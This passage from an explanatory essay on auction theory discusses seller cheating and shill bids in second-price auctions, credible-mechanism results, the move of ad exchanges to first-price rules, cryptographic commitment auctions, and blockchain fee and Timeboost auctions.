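The slow twin loses nothing if buyers receive the resource only after the bidding has stopped. But a network has to carry traffic during the bidding, and a buyer who has no capacity for the first few minutes of a video call can't make up for it later. Blazek and colleagues compared the final results across all the pairs, but didn't add up what the slow twins lost during the bidding.

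### Strategic buyers and changing demand

Every simulated buyer was also truthful and short-sighted. None inflated a bid to make a rival give up units, as A did in the earlier example. No fast buyer tried to profit from knowing that a slow rival couldn't reply in time, though theory gives some reason to worry about this. *From PBS to ePBS* (2026) found that, under a second-price rule used in blockchain auctions, truthful bidding remains an equilibrium however much bidders differ in speed, but other equilibria also exist.

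A buyer's program sends a new bid only if it improves on the last one it sent, whether or not that one has arrived. In the simulated network, the longer a message has been in transit, the less likely it is to arrive in the next second. Blazek and colleagues therefore suggest that even an honest buyer might gain by sending another bid when a message is stuck, even if the new bid is no better, but they haven't tested this.

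The simulations also kept the same 100 buyers with the same values from start to finish. In practice, one user finishes a download, another starts a call, and the equilibrium moves. In *The Progressive Second Price Mechanism in a Stochastic Environment*, Maillé and Tuffin (2003) studied the auction with users who arrive at random and leave after a random time, and found that the results can differ greatly from those with a fixed group. If users come and go faster than the bids can settle, the auction may never reach the equilibrium that the theorems describe, and slow buyers would keep suffering the losses that the twins suffered only at the start.

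*Auctioning for Bandwidth in Communication Networks* describes Maillé and Tuffin's alternative, a multi-bid auction in which each user sends several bids in one message on arrival, each with a quantity and a price. The video service might send 20 units at $12, 40 at $8 and 60 at $4. The seller can then estimate the clearing price, divide the capacity and charge each user for what the others lose. Users don't need to see anyone else's bids or keep revising their own, so a delayed message holds up its sender once instead of at every step.

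Tuffin and Maillé report that truthful bidding and efficiency can both be proved for this auction, and *Pricing the Internet with Multi-Bid Auctions* extends the scheme from a single link to a network. The auction requires longer messages and more computation by the seller. Jia and Caines object that users would need to send many pairs to describe their demand accurately, which brings back some of the burden the two-number bid was meant to avoid.

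## Auctioneers who cannot be trusted

Bidders in a multi-bid auction never see one another's bids, so they have to trust the seller to calculate honestly what they owe, as do bidders in an ordinary sealed second-price auction. Suppose the bids are $100 and $70. The winner should pay $70, but a seller who has read both bids can add a false one of $99 and collect $99. The winner can't distinguish this from a sale in which somebody really bid $99.

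In 1961, Vickrey proposed two safeguards against dishonest sellers. The seller would show the winner the second-highest bid to prove that the price came from a genuine offer. Because a shill could still submit a late bid just under the top one, a trustworthy third party would also hold the bids, certify them, and give them all to the seller at once.

The holder can't stop a seller from arranging a shill bid, but the seller now has to choose the amount without seeing the other bids. Such a bid works like a secret reserve price. It might cost you money, but truthful bidding is still your best strategy because the shill bid, like any rival's, doesn't depend on yours.

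An official who sells on behalf of a government might instead cheat to lower the price. If the bids are $100, $70 and $50, the official and the top bidder could set the price at $50 and bribe the $70 bidder to keep quiet. Vickrey suggested publishing the final terms, so that bidders would notice if the official had ignored their bids. But a bribed bidder won't complain, and Vickrey conceded that this kind of corruption would be a serious disadvantage of his method if nobody could prevent it.

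### What suspicion costs

Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between $0 and $100, and both think there is a probability q that the seller will read the bids and add a shill just below the top one. If the seller cheats, the winner pays their own bid. Against a rival whose bids are spread evenly from zero up, a bid of b wins with a probability proportional to b. If it wins, it pays b/2 on average to an honest seller and b to a cheat. The bidder therefore maximises b × (v − (1 + q)b/2), which gives

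b = v/(1 + q).

With an honest seller, this is the truthful bid. With a certain cheat, it is half of the bidder's value, as in a first-price auction. If bidders put the risk at one in four, someone with a value of $80 bids $64. The table shows the seller's average revenue:

| What bidders expect | Seller is honest | Seller adds a shill bid |
|---|---|---|
| An honest seller | $33 | $67 |
| A one-in-four chance of cheating | $27 | $53 |
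| Certain cheating | $17 | $33 |

Cheating doubles the seller's revenue, whatever the bidders expect. Bidders who know that the seller can read their bids should therefore expect to be cheated, and the seller ends up with $33, the same as in an honest second-price auction with trusting bidders. So a seller gains nothing from being able to cheat when bidders anticipate it, and this ability hurts an honest seller who can't prove their honesty.

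### Why the format was rare

In *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?* (1990), Michael Rothkopf, Thomas Teisberg and Edward Kahn considered several explanations and settled on two: bidders fear that the seller will cheat, and they don't want outsiders to learn their values. If a company bids $100 million for a building site and gets it for $70 million, its suppliers and trade unions learn that it has $30 million to spare.

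The two fears have the same effect on bids. If suppliers can claim a quarter of the gap between the winner's bid and the price, winning costs as much on average as it does with a one-in-four chance of cheating. Someone with a value of $80 in the two-bidder example therefore bids $64 again. The seller's average revenue falls from $33 to $27, and the suppliers get the difference. The bidders' average surplus doesn't change, so the seller bears the whole cost and has a good reason to choose another format. A first-price bid also reveals something about the bidder's value, but outsiders have to guess how far below that value the bid is.

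One reply is that second-price auctions were never as rare as economists thought. The stamp dealers Lucking-Reiley studied used them for decades, selling by mail to customers who couldn't check the other bids. But this partly supports the 1990 explanation, because stamp dealers rely on repeat customers and would lose business if they became known for cheating, and collectors have no suppliers or unions to claim a share of their gains. Auction sites with proxy bidding also resemble Vickrey's trusted holder, although a site that charges commission earns more when the price is higher.

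A seller could deal with the second fear by keeping the winning bid secret. Vickrey saw some advantage in announcing only the price. But hiding more information makes the sale harder for anyone to check.

Publishing all the bids can embarrass even an honest seller. New Zealand sold radio spectrum by second-price auction in 1990, and John McMillan reported in *Selling Spectrum Rights* (1994) that one firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6. A reserve price would have prevented the worst of the embarrassment, but the government had not set one. It later switched to first-price tenders.

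### Credible auctions

Akbarpour and Li (2018) asked in *Credible Mechanisms* why ascending, first-price and second-price auctions have all survived. Their explanation is based on whether the seller can be expected to follow the rules.

The seller in their model talks to each bidder privately, and can break the rules in any way that no single bidder could detect. An auction is credible if the seller has nothing to gain by doing so. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, proved that no auction in the class they study is one-shot, strategy-proof and credible. Each of the three familiar formats has two of the properties:

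| Format, with the best reserve price | One-shot | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

A first-price auction is credible because the winner knows what they bid and will refuse to pay more, so the seller can't do better than sell to the highest bidder for the amount they bid.

In an ascending auction, the seller can pretend that a rival is still bidding, but risks losing the sale. Suppose values are spread evenly up to $100, the reserve is $50, and the last rival drops out at $70. The seller can stop there and collect $70, or invent a rival and try to push the price to $80. The remaining bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere from $70 to $100, so there is a one in three chance that they quit before $80 and the item goes unsold. Inventing a rival therefore brings in about $53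 on average, less than the $70 from stopping. In a sealed auction, the seller would have known that the top bid was $100 and could have charged $99 without risk.

This is also why the reserve price matters. Without one, if a rival dropped out at $20, the seller would be tempted to push the price to $50, which would succeed five times in eight and earn $31 on average. The best reserve removes this temptation.

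The theorem covers only auctions that maximise the seller's revenue and in which losers pay nothing. It assumes that bidders draw private values independently from the same distribution and can't communicate with each other. In a supplement, Akbarpour and Li apply the idea to some auctions of several items and to values that tend to be high or low together.

Whether shilling pays can depend on what the seller knows. If the seller in an ascending auction knew that the two bidders valued the item at $100 and $70, a shill could safely bid up to $99. Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden, in *Shill-Proof Auctions* (2024), call an auction strongly shill-proof if shilling never pays even for a seller who knows every bidder's value. The descending auction is strongly shill-proof because the first bid ends the sale, so a shill could only buy the item. They also prove that any revenue-maximising auction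 that is strongly shill-proof is credible.

The descending auction is vulnerable when the seller has private information, as Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang show in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025). Such a seller can gain by manipulating the timing or the reserve price during the sale. Descending and first-price auctions are then no longer a credible way to get the highest revenue, but the ascending auction still is.

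### The switch in online advertising

Advertising exchanges sell the space on a web page while the page loads. Most of the large ones switched from second-price to first-price auctions in the late 2010s, Google's in 2019. In *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020), Ferreira and Weinberg attribute the change to a desire for transparency, since exchanges often set reserve prices in ways that bidders couldn't see. This fits the trilemma well. The sale has to finish in milliseconds, which is too fast for an ascending auction, so an exchange that wants to be credible has to use first-price rules.

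Distrust may not be the only reason exchanges switched. Publishers had begun offering the same space through several exchanges at once, and second-price auctions work badly in a chain. Suppose one exchange receives bids of $100 and $40, and another receives $70 and $60. If each runs a second-price auction and passes its price on to the publisher, the publisher sees $40 and $60 and chooses the second exchange. The $100 bidder loses to somebody who values the space at $70, and a higher bid wouldn't have helped. Exchanges that pass on the winner's full bid avoid this problem, so they would have had a reason to switch even if everyone had trusted them.

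In April 2025, a US federal court found that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the ad tech market. According to *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026), Google unlawfully tied its exchange, AdX, to the software that publishers use to sell ad space, and created dozens of policies that disadvantaged competitors and manipulated auctions. One of these policies, "Last Look", let AdX see the best price from rival exchanges before setting its own.

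The court announced its remedies on 2 September 2026 and set a 30-day deadline for a final judgment. It refused to order the sale of AdX. Rijo (2026) reports in *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* that it also refused to make Google open-source the auction logic in the publishers' software. Google must instead connect its products to rivals' and share data with them, under a monitor and a technical committee. Montoya reports that the order will last six years, not the fifteen the government wanted. Google also agreed to disclose how its "black-box" auctions work, according to the Department of Justice (2026) in *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google*. The department was still considering its options in mid-September. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* noted that it could appeal against the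 refusal to break up the business.

Disclosing the rules helps bidders, but it doesn't make an auction credible in Akbarpour and Li's sense. A bidder who knows the rules still can't see the other bids, and so can't tell whether the exchange followed the rules. The monitor might be able to tell, and would then be doing part of the job that Vickrey gave to his trusted holder.

### Locking bids with cryptography

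Ferreira and Weinberg wanted to get rid of the holder altogether. Their auction uses cryptographic commitments, which work like locked boxes. You can send one that contains your bid, nobody can see inside until you unlock it, and you can't change what is in it. The auction takes two rounds:

1. Bidders send their commitments to the auctioneer, along with a deposit, and the auctioneer passes the commitments on to everybody.
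2. Bidders unlock their bids, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid or the reserve price.

Anyone who refuses to unlock a bid loses the deposit, which discourages the seller from planting fake bids and unlocking only the useful ones. Suppose the real bids are $88 and $70, and the seller has committed fake bids of $75, $80, $85, $90 and $95. Once the real bids are open, the seller can unlock the fakes up to $85 and hide the other two, raising the price from $70 to $85. This loses money if the two lost deposits total more than $15. The deposits must go to someone other than the seller, who would otherwise lose nothing by forfeiting them. A seller who plans to unlock every fake bid risks no deposit, but the fakes then act only as a secret reserve price, and the auction already has the best reserve.

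So the auction is truthful, maximises revenue and takes only two rounds, and the seller has no reason to cheat. It avoids the trilemma by assuming that the seller can't break the encryption. A seller with unlimited computing power could read the commitments, and Ferreira and Weinberg acknowledge that their auction is not credible under a literal reading of Akbarpour and Li's definition.

Because the auctioneer carries all the messages, it could show different bidders different things. For example, it could get one bidder to unlock its bid early before choosing which fake commitments to send another. This is profitable if extremely high values are common enough, so the proof also requires that high values become rare at least as fast as in an exponential distribution. That excludes the Pareto distribution, which is often used for incomes.

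Chitra and colleagues, in *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023), go further by giving bidders a public channel where everyone sees the same messages. *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (2022) removes almost all the restrictions on bidders' values by allowing more rounds, though the average number stays bounded. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) reports that Ganesh and Zhang have extended the two-round auction to some sales of several items. All these auctions need at least one more round than Vickrey's, and even one extra round of messages is a significant burden for an advertising exchange.

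Commitments keep bids secret only until the second round, when everyone sees them. Outsiders can then learn what the winner was willing to pay, which was the other fear raised in 1990. In *On the Existence of Unconditionally Privacy-Preserving Auction Protocols* (2008), Felix Brandt and Tuomas Sandholm determined whether bidders could work out the result among themselves and reveal nothing else, without relying on a trusted party or on encryption that a powerful enough computer could break.

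Bidders can run a first-price auction privately without a trusted auctioneer, but the process is slow. They can use a descending auction, which reveals only the winner and the price. With 1,000 possible prices, this can take 1,000 rounds, and Brandt and Sandholm proved that no private method is much faster.

Without a trusted auctioneer or cryptographic assumptions, it is provably impossible for more than two bidders to run a second-price auction that reveals only the winner and the price. Two bidders can use an ascending auction, which stops when the loser drops out and so keeps the winner's limit hidden. With three bidders, the first to drop out reveals a bid that nobody needs to know. This remains impossible even if the bidders are willing to reveal who the second-highest bidder is.

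Vickrey had described a machine that comes close. He proposed changing the clock in a Dutch flower auction so that it would keep running, with no lamp lit, when the first buyer pressed a button. When a second buyer pressed, the clock would stop and show the price and the first buyer's identity. Only the result becomes public, but somebody has to trust the machine not to reveal when the first buyer pressed. Brandt and Sandholm's theorem means that without such a machine, bidders have to rely on encryption or give up some privacy.

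### Auctions on a blockchain

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep. Bidders who use one in place of an auctioneer may still have to trust a single computer with their bids. The computers add transactions in batches, called blocks, and on most blockchains one computer at a time decides what goes into the next block. This block producer can see bids, leave them out and add its own.

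Fees for getting a transaction into a block have the same problem. Suppose a block has room for two transactions, users offer $10, $7 and $5, and both winners pay the highest losing offer. The block's producer should collect $5 from each, or $10 in total. If it inserts a fake offer of $6.99, it collects $13.98, and the fake offer costs nothing because it loses. Tim Roughgarden's *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2021) examines whether fee systems give the producer, as well as the users, a reason to be honest, and Vickrey's rule does not. EIP-1559, which Ethereum adopted in 2021, does better because it sets a base fee from recent demand and destroys the money collected from that fee, so the producer gains nothing by raising it. But when demand exceeds the space in the block, users again have to guess what others will offer.

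Banning fake offers wouldn't be enough, because the producer could ask a real user, the one who offered $5, to offer $6.99 and share the proceeds. Hao Chung and Elaine Shi proved in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2023) that if a fee system is strategy-proof for users and prevents profitable deals between the producer and a single user, the producer earns nothing from it. If blocks can fill up, no useful system has both properties.

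Bids for an item whose value keeps changing are even more exposed. In *Multiple Concurrent Proposers*, Garimidi, Neu and Resnick (2025) describe a first-price auction in which Alice bids first and Bob bids a moment later with newer information. If Bob produces the block, he can drop Alice's bid and win with a bid of almost nothing.

Now suppose Bob can see Alice's bid but can't drop it. The item is worth $100 when Alice bids, and by the time Bob bids it will be worth either $110 or $90, with equal probability. If Alice bids $95 and the value rises, Bob matches her bid and wins, because ties go to him in this model. If the value falls, he lets her pay $95 for an item worth $90. A bid of $90 or less never wins. Alice can't make money with any bid, so she bids nothing, and Bob gets the item for free. Garimidi and colleagues show that this happens however small Bob's head start is.

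Alice would do a little better under second-price rules. If she bids $100 and Bob always bids the latest value, she wins only when the item is worth $90, pays $90, and breaks even. But a block producer who receives the proceeds could see her $100 bid and bid $99.99 in response, the late shill bid that Vickrey warned about.

Hiding the bids changes the result far more than removing Bob's head start would. If Bob can neither see nor drop Alice's bid, then under a standard model of price movements the seller's revenue approaches the item's full value as Bob's time advantage shrinks. Encryption alone doesn't achieve this, because a producer who controls the block can refuse encrypted bids. Garimidi and colleagues propose that several computers contribute to each block at once, with the contents hidden until the block is final. They estimate the extra delay at one network round trip.

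### Timeboost

Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, has sold a head start by sealed second-price auction since 17 April 2025. It normally handles transactions in the order they arrive, which rewards whoever has the fastest connection. Under its Timeboost system, one bidder at a time gets an express lane, and everyone else's transactions wait 200 milliseconds.

*TimeBoost* (Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate auction for each minute's head start. Bidding is open for 45 seconds and closes 15 seconds before the minute begins. The reserve price is 0.001 ether, or roughly $3, and if nobody bids more than that, no one gets a head start.

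Bidders have to trust the operator, whose software collects and ranks the bids away from the blockchain. Arbitrum makes past bids available, so a winner can check that the second-highest bid existed. That bid could still be fake, since the record identifies bidders only by their blockchain addresses and a losing bid costs nothing.

The lane is most useful for arbitrage. When the price of a currency jumps on a large exchange such as Binance, the holder of the lane can trade at the old price on Arbitrum before anyone else. The profit depends on how much prices will move in a minute that hasn't started yet, so bidders have to guess, largely at the same thing.

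Bidders don't predict their profits for a given minute very well. Mamageishvili and colleagues studied 43,248 auctions from August 2025. They estimated each winner's profit as if the winner had resold on Binance five seconds after each trade, and counted only the trades that made money. The correlation between winning bids and profits in the same minute was 0.32 for the trading firm Wintermute and 0.26 for its main rival, Selini Capital. Over periods of 30 minutes the correlation passed 0.8, so bidders can recognise a busy half hour but not a busy minute.

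Bidders seem to raise their bids after a profitable minute, too late to benefit from it. In the pools that trade ether for dollars, the price paid for the lane in a given minute explained 3 percent of the variation in that minute's profits, while the price paid for the next minute explained 7 percent of it.

Mamageishvili and colleagues also looked for signs that the lane has a common value. If it does, they argue, the second-highest bid should predict profits better than the highest. It did for Wintermute (0.33 against 0.32) but not for Selini (0.25 against 0.26). These differences are too small to settle the question, and the nature of the product is better evidence.

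It is equally hard to say whether firms bid too much. Wintermute's bids for the month totaled $656,000, and it paid $342,000. Before paying for the lane, it made an estimated $1.275 million from winning trades alone, or $578,000 after subtracting losses on other trades. Its bids were cautious by the first estimate but exceeded the lane's value by the second. Some of the losing trades may have served other purposes, such as reducing risk, so the lane's actual value to Wintermute could be anywhere between the two estimates.

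### Three winners, then one

*The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2025) covers 494,608 Timeboost auctions held up to 13 April 2026. Nearly every auction attracted a bid, but the median number of bids was two. Selini, Wintermute and a service called Kairos together won 99.74 percent of the auctions.

Winning bids averaged 2.46 times the price paid, and half were at least 1.61 times that price. Truthful bidding can produce gaps this large. If two truthful bidders had values spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the winning bid would be at least twice the price half of the time. Messias and Ferreira Torres take the gaps as a sign that the large firms overbid, but detecting overbidding requires comparing bids with what the lane was worth.

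The auctions raised 2,442.84 ether, or about $7.1 million, which is about $14 per auction. Wintermute paid a little under half of the trading profits that Messias and Ferreira Torres attribute to its use of the lane, and Selini paid just under 40 percent of its own. So even with two strong rivals bidding, both firms kept more than half of those profits.

Competition then faded. Kairos buys the lane and resells it one transaction at a time. Around February 2026, it introduced a dedicated service for the kind of arbitrage that Wintermute and Selini do, and both began to use it. From 13 February, Kairos won an average of 91 percent of the auctions. The average price, which had mostly been between $10 and $30, fell to $5.65, and was often only a few dollars. Winning bids stayed well above the prices paid.

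The effect on Arbitrum resembles that of a bidding ring that includes the two strongest bidders. Messias and Ferreira Torres write that the design allows for collusion, but resale could have had the same effect without any agreement not to compete. A firm that can buy priority for a single trade has little reason to bid for a whole minute, unless it expects that minute to be exceptional. The gap between the winning bids and the prices paid doesn't measure Arbitrum's loss, because Kairos would have bid less under first-price rules.

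Messias and Ferreira Torres suggest limits on how often one bidder can win, reserve prices that respond to a lack of competition, and shorter rounds. Limits are easy to evade, since one firm can bid under several names. A higher reserve is the standard remedy when there is only one serious bidder. Winners used the lane in only about 11 percent of the blocks in their minute, so shorter rounds would reduce waste, but bidding might not become easier. Mamageishvili and colleagues found that the correlation between Wintermute's bids and its profits was 0.24 for the first 15 seconds of the minute, which was lower than for the whole minute.
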